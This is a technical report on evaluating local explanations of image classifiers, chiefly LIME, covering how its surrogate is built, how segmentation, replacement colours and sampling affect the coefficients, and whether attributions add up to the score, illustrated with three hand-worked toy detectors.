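# Evaluating local explanations of image classifiers: completeness, faithfulness and communicated importance

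## What a local explanation of an image classifier is meant to do

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a number for each class it can recognise, such as "husky" or "wolf". A local explanation shows a person which parts of one picture led to one of those numbers. Interest in such explanations grew quickly from about 2016. By then, neural networks with millions of parameters had taken over image recognition, and even their builders could not tell from the parameters why a network gave a particular answer.

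People mostly ask for explanations for practical reasons. A clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may be looking for the misleading feature behind an error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives both examples. An online marketplace that rejects a customer's photograph as a fake has to defend the rejection if the customer appeals. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an explanation could serve as evidence in such an appeal.

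### Scores, attributions and heatmaps

The *score* is the number a classifier gives to one class for one image. It is usually a probability between 0 and 1, though some researchers prefer the logit, the raw value the network turns into a probability at the last step. Each explanation deals with one class. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran Google's Inception network on a picture containing an acoustic guitar. The network gave 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador", and they explained each score separately. The explanation for "electric guitar" picked out the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable, since the two instruments have much the same fretboard.

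An explanation is *post-hoc* if a separate procedure computes it after training, without changing the classifier. The alternative is a model whose workings a person can follow directly, which the website Explainable Intelligent Systems calls "ante-hoc" explainable. *SAP-ViT* (2026) describes a hybrid of the two, a medical image classifier that breaks its prediction down patch by patch as part of making it.

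A local explanation concerns a single image. The University of Washington's *LIME* page describes the aim as reflecting the classifier's behaviour "around" the instance, meaning on the image itself and on altered versions of it. An explanation that is right for one image may be useless for another, because a feature that matters a great deal across thousands of images may have no effect in a particular one.

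Most post-hoc explanations of images consist of attributions. An *attribution* is a number giving the share of a pixel or region in the score, and it is negative if that part counted against the class. A *heatmap*, or saliency map, displays these numbers as colours over the picture. Some tools show less detail. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, works with superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. It usually highlights only the patches with the largest positive numbers. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives an example in which five highlighted patches explain why a network recognised a lion.

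The numbers come from two main sorts of procedure. One hides parts of the image and records what happens to the score. In its simplest form the attribution of a part is a difference:

attribution of the part = score of the full image − score of the image with that part hidden

LIME is a more elaborate method of the same kind. It hides many random combinations of patches and fits a simple linear model, called the local surrogate, to the resulting scores. Such methods work on any classifier because they only involve feeding in images and reading the scores.

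Gradient methods calculate how fast the class score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter or darker, without hiding any part of the image. This requires access to the inside of the network. The simplest method takes the size of the derivative, written |∂F/∂x| in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), where F is the class score and x is the pixel. Others average such derivatives over many noisy copies of the image, or add them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, combines gradients with the activity of a layer inside the network. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), post-hoc explanations of image classifiers most commonly rely on gradients or on attention, the weights with which a transformer network relates one patch of the image to another. Changing a pixel slightly and removing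 an object test different things, so they may not rank the parts of an image in the same order.

### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues made the case for local explanations with a classifier they trained to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the frame, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They had made a bad classifier on purpose, to find out whether people would notice. Retellings tend to omit this detail. For example, the University of California, Irvine, reporting a talk by Singh, presents the classifier as a student's quick project that seemed to work at first.

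Twenty-seven graduate students, who had each taken at least one machine learning course, looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, and the two errors were on a picture of a wolf without snow and a picture of a husky with snow. Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow or the background. After the students saw the same pictures again with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

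The group was small, and some of the change may come from looking a second time, since every student answered twice and nobody looked again without explanations. An increase from 12 to 25 is still hard to explain by that alone. Van Busschbach (2023) repeated the technical half of the experiment in a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, with ten training photographs per class. The snow appeared in the explanations again, although the results depended heavily on the settings for hiding patches.

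The husky example was a fairly easy case for an explanation, though. The shortcut, snow, was clearly visible in one area of the picture, so the explanation only had to show the students where to look. They did not need to know whether the snow contributed half of the score or nearly all of it.

Shortcuts of this kind also occur in models newer than the classifiers of 2016. *SpurLens* (2025) lists snow among the misleading cues for "dog sled" in multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text. Other shortcuts are much harder to locate in an image. Kuturin and colleagues built a detector of AI-generated product photographs that reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The genuine photographs in their collection were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When they converted the generated test images to WebP, the figure dropped to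 0.7254, because the detector had mostly learned to recognise the file format. Compression affects the whole picture, so there is no particular region for a heatmap to highlight. Ribeiro and colleagues had anticipated this limit, noting that a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" cannot be explained by which patches are present or absent.

An explanation of such a detector can still look good. Kuturin and colleagues warn that a heatmap can look convincing and come out the same on every run without having any connection to what drives the model's score.

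### Three demands

A user of attributions, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put it, wants to know "which features mattered, and by how much?" Three demands follow from taking that question seriously:

- The attributions should account for the whole score, with nothing left over (completeness).
- They should be true to the model, whether or not the model's grounds are ones a person would approve of (faithfulness).
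- The explanation should tell the viewer how much each part matters, beyond which parts matter at all (graded importance).

Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, started from slightly different demands from these. They wanted explanations that people can understand and that match the classifier's behaviour near the image in question. They also wanted a method that works on any model and helps people judge the model as a whole. They did not require the numbers to add up to a particular total. That requirement came into the field largely from game theory, where it governs how players should divide a joint payoff, and Sarpong and Commey now describe it as the closest thing the field has to a universal target.

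One explanation may not be able to meet all three demands. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that nobody can take in hundreds or thousands of weights, even if each one can be inspected. Showing only five patches solves that problem but leaves out what the other patches contributed. Highlighting all five identically also leaves out how their contributions compare.

### Why there is usually no answer key

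Checking a classifier is easy in principle, because people can label the photographs and count how often the classifier is right. Explanations have no such labels, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason they are difficult to evaluate.

A local explanation should identify the features that influence the model's answer, even when the model relies on something irrelevant. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish these features from the ones that make the label correct, since "ground truth" can mean either. Outlining the wolf in every wolf picture and checking whether the explanation stays inside the outline would therefore be a poor test, because the correct explanation of the husky classifier's answers lies outside the animal. For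 real photographs, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls ground truth about what influences the model "fundamentally ill-defined", because a network may use shortcuts that nobody knows about in advance.

One way to look for the influential features is to remove part of the image and see how the classifier's score changes. But the removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and the replacement can affect the score too. Explainable Intelligent Systems gives the example of a toucan. If the procedure hides patches by painting them black, hiding the bird's black body changes the image very little, so the body may appear unimportant regardless of how much the classifier relies on it.

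Even when the model is fully known, the correct explanation can depend on the reference state with which the input is compared. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so that the output is 1. If both inputs are 0 in the reference state, two standard methods give each input half of the credit. If only the first input is 1 in the reference state, one of those methods, integrated gradients, gives the second input all of the credit. Both results are valid for their reference states, although the model and its output are the same. An answer key therefore needs a stated reference as well as a known model.

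Researchers who want to check explanations against known importance values therefore tend to build datasets that provide them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used silhouettes of artificial birds assembled from six parts, such as beak, wings and tail. Removing a part from these pictures leaves no hole, and the training images included birds with missing parts, so the network was used to incomplete birds. They defined a part's true importance as the drop in score when it was removed, and compared six explanation methods with these values. On a similarity measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the averages ranged from 0.29 for LIME to 0.38 for the best gradient methods. LIME scored 0.93 on a second measure, which tests whether a method separates relevant places from irrelevant ones and where guessing gives 0.5. These results show that LIME located the bird but distributed importance poorly among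 its parts.

Those figures depend on the answer key, which rates each part's importance by the effect of removing only that part. This rule is reasonable, but it can understate the importance of parts that can substitute for each other.

### Three toy detectors

A simpler way to get a known answer is to replace the network with a model defined by hand. *ShapBPT* (2026) reports one such experiment, with an "ideal" model whose score is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. Garreau and Mardaoui wanted to know whether LIME makes sense on the simplest models before anyone trusts it on deep networks. One of their test cases was a shape detector that scores 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise.

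Three similar detectors are small enough to work through by hand. Each takes as input an image with three parts, A, B and C, which can each be visible (1) or hidden (0). For example, the image could show a bicycle, with the frame as A and the two wheels as B and C.

- The **ALL** detector scores 1 only if A, B and C are all visible. It insists on the complete bicycle. As a formula, its score is A × B × C.
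- The **EITHER** detector scores 1 if B or C is visible, or both. Any wheel will do, and the frame is irrelevant. Its score is B + C − B × C, where the last term prevents two visible wheels from counting twice.
- The **MIXED** detector scores 1 if A is visible together with B or C. It wants the frame and at least one wheel, so its score is A × (B + C − B × C).

A mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks each part as hidden or shown. Three parts give eight possible masks, and the table lists every score the detectors can produce.

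| A | B | C | ALL | EITHER | MIXED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real classifiers give scores between 0 and 1, and hiding part of a photograph always means putting something else in its place. The toy detectors avoid both complications, so if an explanation of one of them is wrong, the problem is the explanation method.

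In the top and bottom rows, all three detectors score the complete image 1 and the empty one 0, so they differ only in the six rows between. A is essential to MIXED and irrelevant to EITHER, while in ALL no part raises the score unless the other two are present. A linear surrogate can only represent a sum of separate contributions from A, B and C, and none of the three scores is such a sum.

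## How a local surrogate is built: cutting the image, hiding parts and fitting a line

LIME fits a linear surrogate to any classifier, and the resulting coefficients depend on how the program divides the image, what it puts over the hidden parts and which masks it randomly draws. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the procedure with the original software's default settings.

### From image to coefficients

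The program first divides the picture into patches called superpixels. By default it uses quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates (three for colour, two for position) and groups points that cluster together. An ordinary photograph is divided into between 60 and 100 superpixels.

Next, the program flips a fair coin for each patch to decide whether to show it. One round of flips produces one mask z, with z_j = 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The default replacement for a hidden patch is its own mean colour, so a patch of brown fur turns into a flat brown shape with the same outline. For every pixel in patch j:

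new pixel = z_j × original pixel + (1 − z_j) × replacement pixel

The user can also pick one colour, such as black, for all hidden patches.

The program makes 1,000 masked images this way, runs the classifier on all of them and records the score for the class in question. It then gives each image a weight according to how close it is to the original:

weight = exp(−D² / (2ν²))

Here D is the cosine distance between the image's mask and the all-ones mask of the untouched picture. The kernel width ν (nu), 0.25 by default, controls how quickly the weight falls as D grows. Because the masks contain only zeros and ones, D equals 1 − √(share of patches visible). The weight therefore depends only on how many patches are hidden, not on which ones or how large they are.

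The last step is the fit. The surrogate is a linear formula with one coefficient per patch and a constant:

g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b_d z_d

The program chooses the coefficients that make this quantity as small as possible:

sum over all masked images of weight × (classifier's score − g(z))² + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

This is weighted ridge regression. The first term penalises differences between the surrogate's predictions and the classifier's scores, and the second penalises large coefficients. Since λ is 1 and there are many more masked images than patches, the second term has little effect, and Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their analysis. The program then highlights the five patches with the largest positive coefficients, usually without showing the coefficients.

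Other tools have different defaults. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the original program, uses 5,000 samples and a kernel width of 25. DEEL-AI's version uses 150 samples, Euclidean distance and a kernel width of 45. Two people who report using LIME may therefore have run rather different procedures.

### How local the surrogate is

An image with half its patches hidden is at a distance of 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293, from the original. The default kernel width gives it a weight of exp(−0.0858 / 0.125), or about 0.50. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

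| Share of patches hidden | Weight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

The weights give lightly altered images the most influence on the surrogate, but the coin flips that decide which patches to hide rarely produce such images. In an image with 72 patches, about 95 masks in 100 hide between 28 and 44 of them, and a set of 1,000 random masks will almost never include one that hides a quarter or fewer. The weights therefore only adjust the relative influence of images that have already lost about half their content. LIME's "local" neighbourhood includes images that a person might struggle to recognise.

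Narrowing the kernel would not help much, because only a handful of images would keep any real weight. A better remedy is to raise the probability of keeping each patch. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used a probability of 0.7 to explain networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures.

### What the coefficients settle on

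As the number of sampled masks grows, the coefficients approach fixed values. Garreau and Mardaoui proved this for any classifier with bounded scores, but their guarantee is very loose. The required number of samples grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and with a factor of e^(4/ν²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default kernel width. Checking whether 1,000 samples bring the coefficients close to their limits therefore requires repeated runs.

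The general expression for the limit is complicated, but it becomes simple when the kernel is so wide that all masked images count equally:

b_j = 2 × (E[f | z_j = 1] − E[f])

E[f] is the classifier's average score over all masks, and E[f | z_j = 1] is its average over the masks that show patch j. Each patch is visible in half the masks, so E[f] lies midway between the average with the patch and the average without it. The coefficient is therefore the average score with the patch visible minus the average score with it hidden. With cosine distance and DIANNA's default width of 25, the weights never fall below 0.999, so the formula is practically exact given enough samples.

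For example, the MIXED detector scores 1 when a mask shows the bicycle's frame (A) and at least one wheel (B or C). Three of the eight masks score 1, so E[f] is 3/8. Of the four masks that show the frame, three score 1, an average of 3/4, so the frame's coefficient is 2 × (3/4 − 3/8) = 3/4. Of the four masks that show wheel B, two score 1, which gives B a coefficient of 2 × (1/2 − 3/8) = 1/4, and C gets the same. The table gives the results for all three detectors, along with the surrogate fit, R².

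| Detector | A | B | C | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.43 |
| EITHER | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| MIXED | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.73 |

These coefficients are sensible, within limits. The frame's coefficient is zero for the detector that ignores the frame and the largest of all the patches for the detector that can't work without it. Garreau and Mardaoui similarly found that, for their shape detectors, a patch containing the whole shape gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0.

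If the shape extends over p patches, the wide-kernel formula gives each patch a coefficient of 1/2^(p−1), as it does for ALL, where p is 3. (Garreau and Mardaoui print 1/2^p, but that would give 1/2 for a shape inside a single patch, where they derive 1.) The coefficient halves with each additional patch, so when a shape is cut into six patches, each gets only about 0.03, although the detector fails if any one of them is missing. A fine segmentation can therefore make an object look negligible in the explanation even when it is decisive for the classifier.

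### Surrogate fit

Surrogate fit measures how well the linear formula reproduces the classifier's scores on the masked images:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the surrogate) / (squared error of always guessing the average score)

Both errors use the same weights as the regression. A value of 1 means the surrogate reproduces every score, and a value of 0 means it does no better than a constant. For ALL, the surrogate gives the complete bicycle 0.5 and the empty picture −0.25, while the detector gives the complete bicycle 1.

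A poor fit arises because the effect of one patch depends on which others are visible. Random error cannot explain it, since a classifier normally returns the same score for the same image. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a photograph of a dog, cut into 11 patches, which the Inception network scored at 83% for "Eskimo dog" when the full picture was visible. LIME gave the two most important patches coefficients of about 0.4 and 0.3, which suggests that adding the second to the first should raise the score by about 30 percentage points. With only the first patch visible, the score was already 77%, and adding the second raised it only to 81%.

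Re Depaolini and Hasson hold that the coefficients do not count as explanations when the fit is poor, so they calculate the fit for every image. That is the right rule for anyone who wants to know how the classifier works on the picture. The coefficients still have a narrower meaning as averages over masks, and each 1/4 for ALL is exactly right in that sense. But the average describes no actual case, because making the frame visible raises the score by 1 if both wheels are there and by 0 otherwise.

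A high R² shows only that the surrogate closely matches the classifier's scores on one set of masked images, made with one way of cutting the image and one replacement for the hidden parts. If the classifier treats masked images differently from real ones, the surrogate can still give a misleading account of how the photograph was classified.

### Where the cuts fall

LIME gives all the pixels in a patch the same number. If a patch covers half of a wheel and some of the road behind it, the road pixels get the same number as the wheel pixels, even if only the wheel affected the prediction. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters using a network that identifies which colour covers the most pixels among several coloured shapes. They set the network's weights by hand because a trained network may get every answer right without using all the features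 its designers intended it to use. In one of their examples, a trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge of the picture.

Since they had built the network, Zhang and colleagues knew which pixels counted. They scored explanations with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the attribution covers the relevant pixels and little else. They ran LIME with three segmentation algorithms:

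- With Felzenszwalb's method, which looks for edges, LIME failed to reach 0.5.
- With quickshift it reached 0.5 but not 0.6.
- With SAM (Segment Anything), a large neural network trained to outline objects, it passed both thresholds.

The classifier was the same each time, so whether LIME passed depended only on the segmentation. The test was easy for SAM, however, because plain shapes on a plain background have obvious outlines, and the network used those outlines. In a photograph, the classifier may rely on a texture or a corner that no object outline isolates.

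The usual tools have more difficulty with scanned documents. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. They then explained its answers for invoices, budgets and forms. Many of the pages carry an identification code that reveals their category, and earlier research had found that networks use this code as a shortcut. A good explanation should reveal the shortcut, just as LIME revealed the snow behind the wolves.

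Telnoff and colleagues compared two common superpixel algorithms, quickshift and SLIC, with segmentations made for documents. SLIC produces compact patches of similar size. The simplest document segmentation used a text recognition program to draw a box around each piece of text and treated each box as a patch. Surrogate fit was 0.557 with the text boxes, 0.389 with quickshift and 0.218 with SLIC.

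They then examined 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, the identification code was the most important patch on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five patches on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and on one page it ranked 71st. The code is small, and SLIC tends to merge it with the blank paper around it. An analyst who looked only at the top five SLIC patches would have missed the shortcut on those ten pages.

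The comparison measures how often SLIC agrees with the text boxes, which are used as the standard, so it does not prove that the code was decisive on each of the 15 pages. The network's known reliance on such codes makes this likely. Text boxes also have a limitation, because a segmentation made only of text cannot assign any importance to a ruled line or a logo.

Some researchers choose a segmentation by checking the explanations against human judgement. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, used LIME to explain a network that detects malaria in images of blood cells, and compared LIME's top patch with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection. On a scale where 1 is a perfect overlap, default quickshift averaged 0.52. Tuning its settings for this task raised that to 0.89, and the best algorithm, Compact-Watershed,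 reached 0.98. These figures measure agreement with people, so an explanation that correctly showed the network relying on a shortcut would have scored badly.

A user can also draw the patches. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) built *LIMEcraft*, in which the user outlines an object, such as a skin lesion, and the program subdivides the areas inside and outside the outline. They had found that automatic segmentation fails on noisy images, partly covered objects and patterns like zebra stripes. A hand-drawn outline avoids many of these failures, but it also organises the explanation around what the user already thinks is important, so a shortcut that nobody suspects may not get a patch of its own.

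### What fills the gaps

A coefficient compares a patch with its replacement. Garreau and Mardaoui's result for linear models makes this exact. If the classifier multiplies each pixel by some weight and adds up the results, LIME's coefficient for patch j is:

b_j = sum over the pixels in patch j of (classifier's weight × (original pixel − replacement pixel))

If a patch and its replacement are the same colour, the difference is zero and so is the coefficient, no matter how large the classifier's weights are. This causes the problem with the black toucan that Explainable Intelligent Systems describes. Garreau and Mardaoui produced the same effect with a handwritten digit on a black background. When the replacement colour was black, an entirely black patch got a coefficient of zero, although the model had large weights there.

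Filling a hidden patch with its mean colour can miss the patch's influence for a different reason. Suppose the classifier adds up the brightness of the patch's pixels, weighting each equally. The fill leaves the total unchanged, so the patch's coefficient is zero however bright it is. The fill also hardly changes a patch that was already nearly uniform, so that patch stays visible when it is supposed to be hidden.

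Sokol and Flach applied this point to the husky example. Snow replaced with its mean colour is still off-white and looks like snow, which they took as a reason to doubt LIME's results for snowy backgrounds. But a replacement that resembles snow should make the snow seem less important than it is. If the explanation highlights the snow anyway, the classifier probably relies on it at least as much as the coefficients suggest.

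Sokol and Flach ran LIME twice on a photograph of a dog, using the same masks and changing only the colour that filled the hidden patches. With mean colours, the two leading patches had coefficients of 0.409 and 0.326. With black, the coefficients were 0.299 and 0.332, so the order reversed. The effect on the classifier was larger. When they hid everything except the leading patch, the predicted probability of "Eskimo dog" was 77% with mean colours and 9% with black. The top prediction with black was "Siberian husky", at 59%.

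Even a small error in the replacement colour can matter. Zhang and colleagues tested the simple method of hiding one region at a time on their hand-built network. The method passed when the replacement was the images' true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when the colour was wrong.

Masked images are also unlike any in the classifier's training data. If hiding a patch lowers the score, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the unfamiliar flat shape left in the patch's place, and the regression cannot separate the two. Blurring a patch changes the image less than painting over it, but leaves rough colours and shapes, which may be all the evidence the classifier uses.

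The most ambitious alternative is to fill the hidden parts with generated content. An inpainting model is a neural network that fills a gap in a picture with something plausible, such as more grass where a dog was standing. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) took a photograph that a network had classified as "band-aid". LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of the eight fixed-colour replacements they tried, which included black, the patch's own mean colour and the average colour of its neighbours. It did when they filled the gaps with an inpainting model called LaMa, a combination they named LILI.

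This is only one picture, and they chose it because ordinary LIME failed on it. To test more broadly how realistic the masked images were, they compared 50,000 of them with 10,000 real photographs. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features a neural network extracts, so lower is better. LILI scored 6.7 and ordinary LIME 30.5. LIME-G, an earlier variant with an older inpainting model, scored 56.5, worse than ordinary LIME's flat colour, so the realism of generated content depends on the model that generates it.

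The explanations themselves improved less. Lindl and colleagues cropped 100 images to the areas each explanation marked as important and checked whether the network still recognised the class. On their scale, where lower is better, the best version of LILI averaged −1.82 and LIME −1.63. Scores for individual images varied much more than this difference of 0.19, with the middle half spanning about 1.1. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.4 for LIME.

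Inpainting can also restore the object it was meant to remove. In one picture, the mask left thin traces of three rose hips around its edge, and LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from them. The score stayed high, which would make the patch look unimportant. Lindl and colleagues therefore extended each hidden area by a few pixels to cover the traces. This makes neighbouring patches overlap, so hiding one also removes a strip of the next.

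### Repeated runs

Each run of LIME draws new masks, so two runs on the same image give somewhat different coefficients. Stability is the degree to which repeated runs agree. For a wide kernel and many more samples than patches, ordinary regression theory gives a rough idea of how far a coefficient will wander:

standard error ≈ 2s / √n

Here s is the typical size of the surrogate's prediction errors and n is the number of masked images. If s is 0.2, 1,000 images give a standard error of about 0.013, so two patches whose true coefficients differ by 0.01 will often swap ranks from one run to the next. With 150 images, the standard error is at least 0.033. Halving the standard error takes four times as many queries.

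Lindl and colleagues measured stability by explaining each of 100 images ten times, with the same patches but new masks each time. They compared the rankings of the ten most important patches using Kendall's W, which is 0 if the rankings show no agreement and 1 if they are identical.

| Method | Replacement | Mean Kendall's W | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | mean colour | 0.889 | 0.080 |
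| LILI | LaMa inpainting | 0.852 | 0.109 |
| LIME-G | older inpainting model | 0.723 | 0.184 |

So 1,000 samples are enough for a fairly steady top ten on ordinary photographs, despite the enormous number in the theoretical guarantee. Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons why inpainting is less stable. An inpainting model's fill depends on which other patches are hidden, whereas a flat colour is always the same. The overlap between the extended patches adds to the variation.

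Stability also depends on the number of patches. Telnoff and colleagues compared repeated runs using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order every time. The correlation was 0.975 for a grid of 16 rectangles and 0.933 for text boxes, but it dropped to 0.615 when they combined the text boxes with a grid of 300 cells. With many small patches, the coefficients are small and close together, so a little noise can reorder them.

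An explanation can be repeatable and still be unreliable. More samples bring the coefficients closer to their limit, but that limit depends on the patches and the replacement. With black as the replacement, the toucan's black body will get a low coefficient in every run. On the scanned pages, SLIC's explanations were more repeatable than quickshift's, with a rank correlation of 0.792 against 0.432, but its surrogates fitted worse and it regularly obscured the identification codes. In Lindl and colleagues' comparison, ordinary LIME was the most stable of the three methods but missed the band-aid, which the slightly less stable LILI found.

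Fixing the random seed makes the program draw the same masks and produce the same output on every run. Sokol and Flach call this an "illusion of stability". A different seed would still give a different answer, but the user no longer sees this uncertainty.

### Variants and their costs

Researchers have proposed a great many repairs. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, catalogued 48 variants of LIME for images, text and other data, and 20 of them address instability. They intervene at different points:

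- S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs. The price is more queries to the classifier when the answer is "many".
- BayLIME starts from a prior guess about the coefficients and updates it with the samples. The prior can steady the result, but a poor one can also pull it in the wrong direction.
- OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against surrogate fit, on the understanding that the user cannot have the most of both.
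- GLIME draws its masks from a distribution that stays closer to the original image, which deals with the problem that coin flips almost never produce a lightly altered picture.
- SLICE blurs the hidden patches by an amount that adapts to the image and selects patches partly by whether their coefficients keep the same sign.
- DSEG-LIME, by Knab and colleagues themselves, takes its patches from a model such as SAM and lets the user switch between coarse and fine divisions. The explanation then depends on a second neural network.

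It is hard to say which of these methods is best. Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half of them, and many of the papers compare their variant only with the original LIME, so a variant that beats the original may still be worse than earlier variants.

The 2026 studies measured several properties side by side. Text boxes improved both stability and fit over ordinary superpixels, but they only suit pages of text. LILI made the masked images far more realistic but was somewhat slower and less stable.

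Most of these repairs keep the linear formula, and no linear formula can reproduce all eight of MIXED's scores while the frame and the wheels are separate patches. Some other variants in the catalogue replace the formula. Sokol and Flach use a regression tree, which tests one patch at a time. For MIXED, the tree would first check whether the frame is visible and return 0 if it is not. Otherwise it would check one wheel and then, if necessary, the other. This tree reproduces all eight scores, so R² is 1.

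For real images, Sokol and Flach let the tree grow until it fits well enough. At each end point, they then replace the tree's estimate with the classifier's actual score for the least altered image that belongs there. This makes the tree exactly right for those images, though it may still be wrong for others that reach the same end point. A tree covering every combination of 60 patches would need 2⁶⁰ end points, so in practice the tree has to be short and leave out most patches. Its most direct output is a set of rules, such as "frame and at least one wheel", which a reader cannot directly convert into a share of the score for each part.

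## Completeness: do the parts add up to the score?

Anyone who reads LIME's coefficients as shares of the score needs to know what total they are shares of. Completeness is the requirement that the attributions add up to one particular difference:

sum of the attributions = score of the image − score of the reference

The reference is a second input that stands for "nothing there". For a method that hides patches, the reference is the image with every patch hidden. Under LIME's default settings, this is a mosaic of flat colours. If a photograph scores 0.83 for some class and its mosaic scores 0.10, complete attributions total 0.73. If the patches are replaced with black instead and the all-black image scores 0.01, complete attributions total 0.82.

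Game theorists call this property efficiency. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define it for one stated reference, whereas other definitions require it for every reference at once. They show that the stronger requirement leads to a contradiction, because a set of attributions has a single sum but the difference on the right-hand side changes with the reference.

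"Complete" can also mean that an explanation covers everything the model does. The regression tree for the MIXED detector is complete in that sense because it reproduces all eight scores, but it doesn't assign a number to any part. A third meaning is that an explanation identifies every region that matters. Attributions of 1 for the frame and 0 for each wheel add up to MIXED's score of 1, but they leave out both wheels.

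In this report, completeness always means the equation, though elsewhere the word can also be general praise or overlap in meaning with "faithful". In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) call one method the "most complete explanation" partly because it has many other desirable properties. They also report that game theorists call a linear approximation "faithful" if it is exactly right for the full set of players and for the empty set. That condition guarantees that the equation holds but does not limit the errors for any other set of players.

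### Why LIME's coefficients need not add up

With a wide kernel and no penalty on large coefficients, LIME's coefficient for a patch approaches the average score with the patch visible minus the average score with it hidden. Each mask that hides patch j has a twin that shows j and is otherwise identical. Pairing the twins turns the coefficient into an average of differences:

b_j = average, over all sets S of the other patches, of (score with S and j visible − score with only S visible)

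This is the Banzhaf value. John Banzhaf proposed the original version in a law review in the 1960s to measure each voter's power when votes carry different weights. Hammer and Holzman showed in 1992 that a linear formula fitted with equal weights has Banzhaf values as its coefficients. Covert and colleagues connected this result to LIME and gave a short proof.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, changing the constant slightly cannot reduce the squared error. The surrogate's errors must therefore sum to zero over all masks. By the same argument for patch j's coefficient, the errors also sum to zero over the masks that show j, and so over the masks that hide it. The surrogate's average thus equals the classifier's average in each half. The surrogate's average changes by b_j from the masks that hide j to the masks that show it, because every other patch is visible equally often in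 both halves, so the classifier's average must change by b_j too.

Real runs of LIME come close to this ideal. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compared the two sets of formulas numerically for 10 to 25 features and found almost no difference at the default kernel widths. Their image kernel is somewhat wider than the one Garreau and Mardaoui describe, but this matters little for a typical photograph, because with 72 patches the narrower kernel has much the same effect as showing each patch 51% of the time instead of 50%.

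The shortfall is easiest to see in a detector that needs all of p parts. Its average score is 1/2^p over all masks and 1/2^(p−1) over the masks that show one given part, so each coefficient is 2 × (1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 2^(1−p). The p coefficients add up to p × 2^(1−p). This sum is 1 for one or two parts, 3/4 for three, 1/2 for four and about 0.19 for six, but the difference it should account for is always 1.

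Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's explanations are linear. If a score is the sum of several functions, its coefficients are the sums of those functions' coefficients, apart from sampling noise and a small effect of the penalty. Since any score that depends only on the mask can be written as a sum of products, this shows exactly where a total goes wrong. MIXED's score is

A × B + A × C − A × B × C

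LIME assigns 1/2 to each member of a product of two parts, so it distributes all of that product. The product of all three parts has a coefficient of −1, but LIME assigns only −1/4 to each member, a total of −3/4. MIXED's attributions therefore add up to 1 + 1 − 3/4 = 5/4. EITHER contains no product of more than two parts, and its attributions of 0, 1/2 and 1/2 add up to 1.

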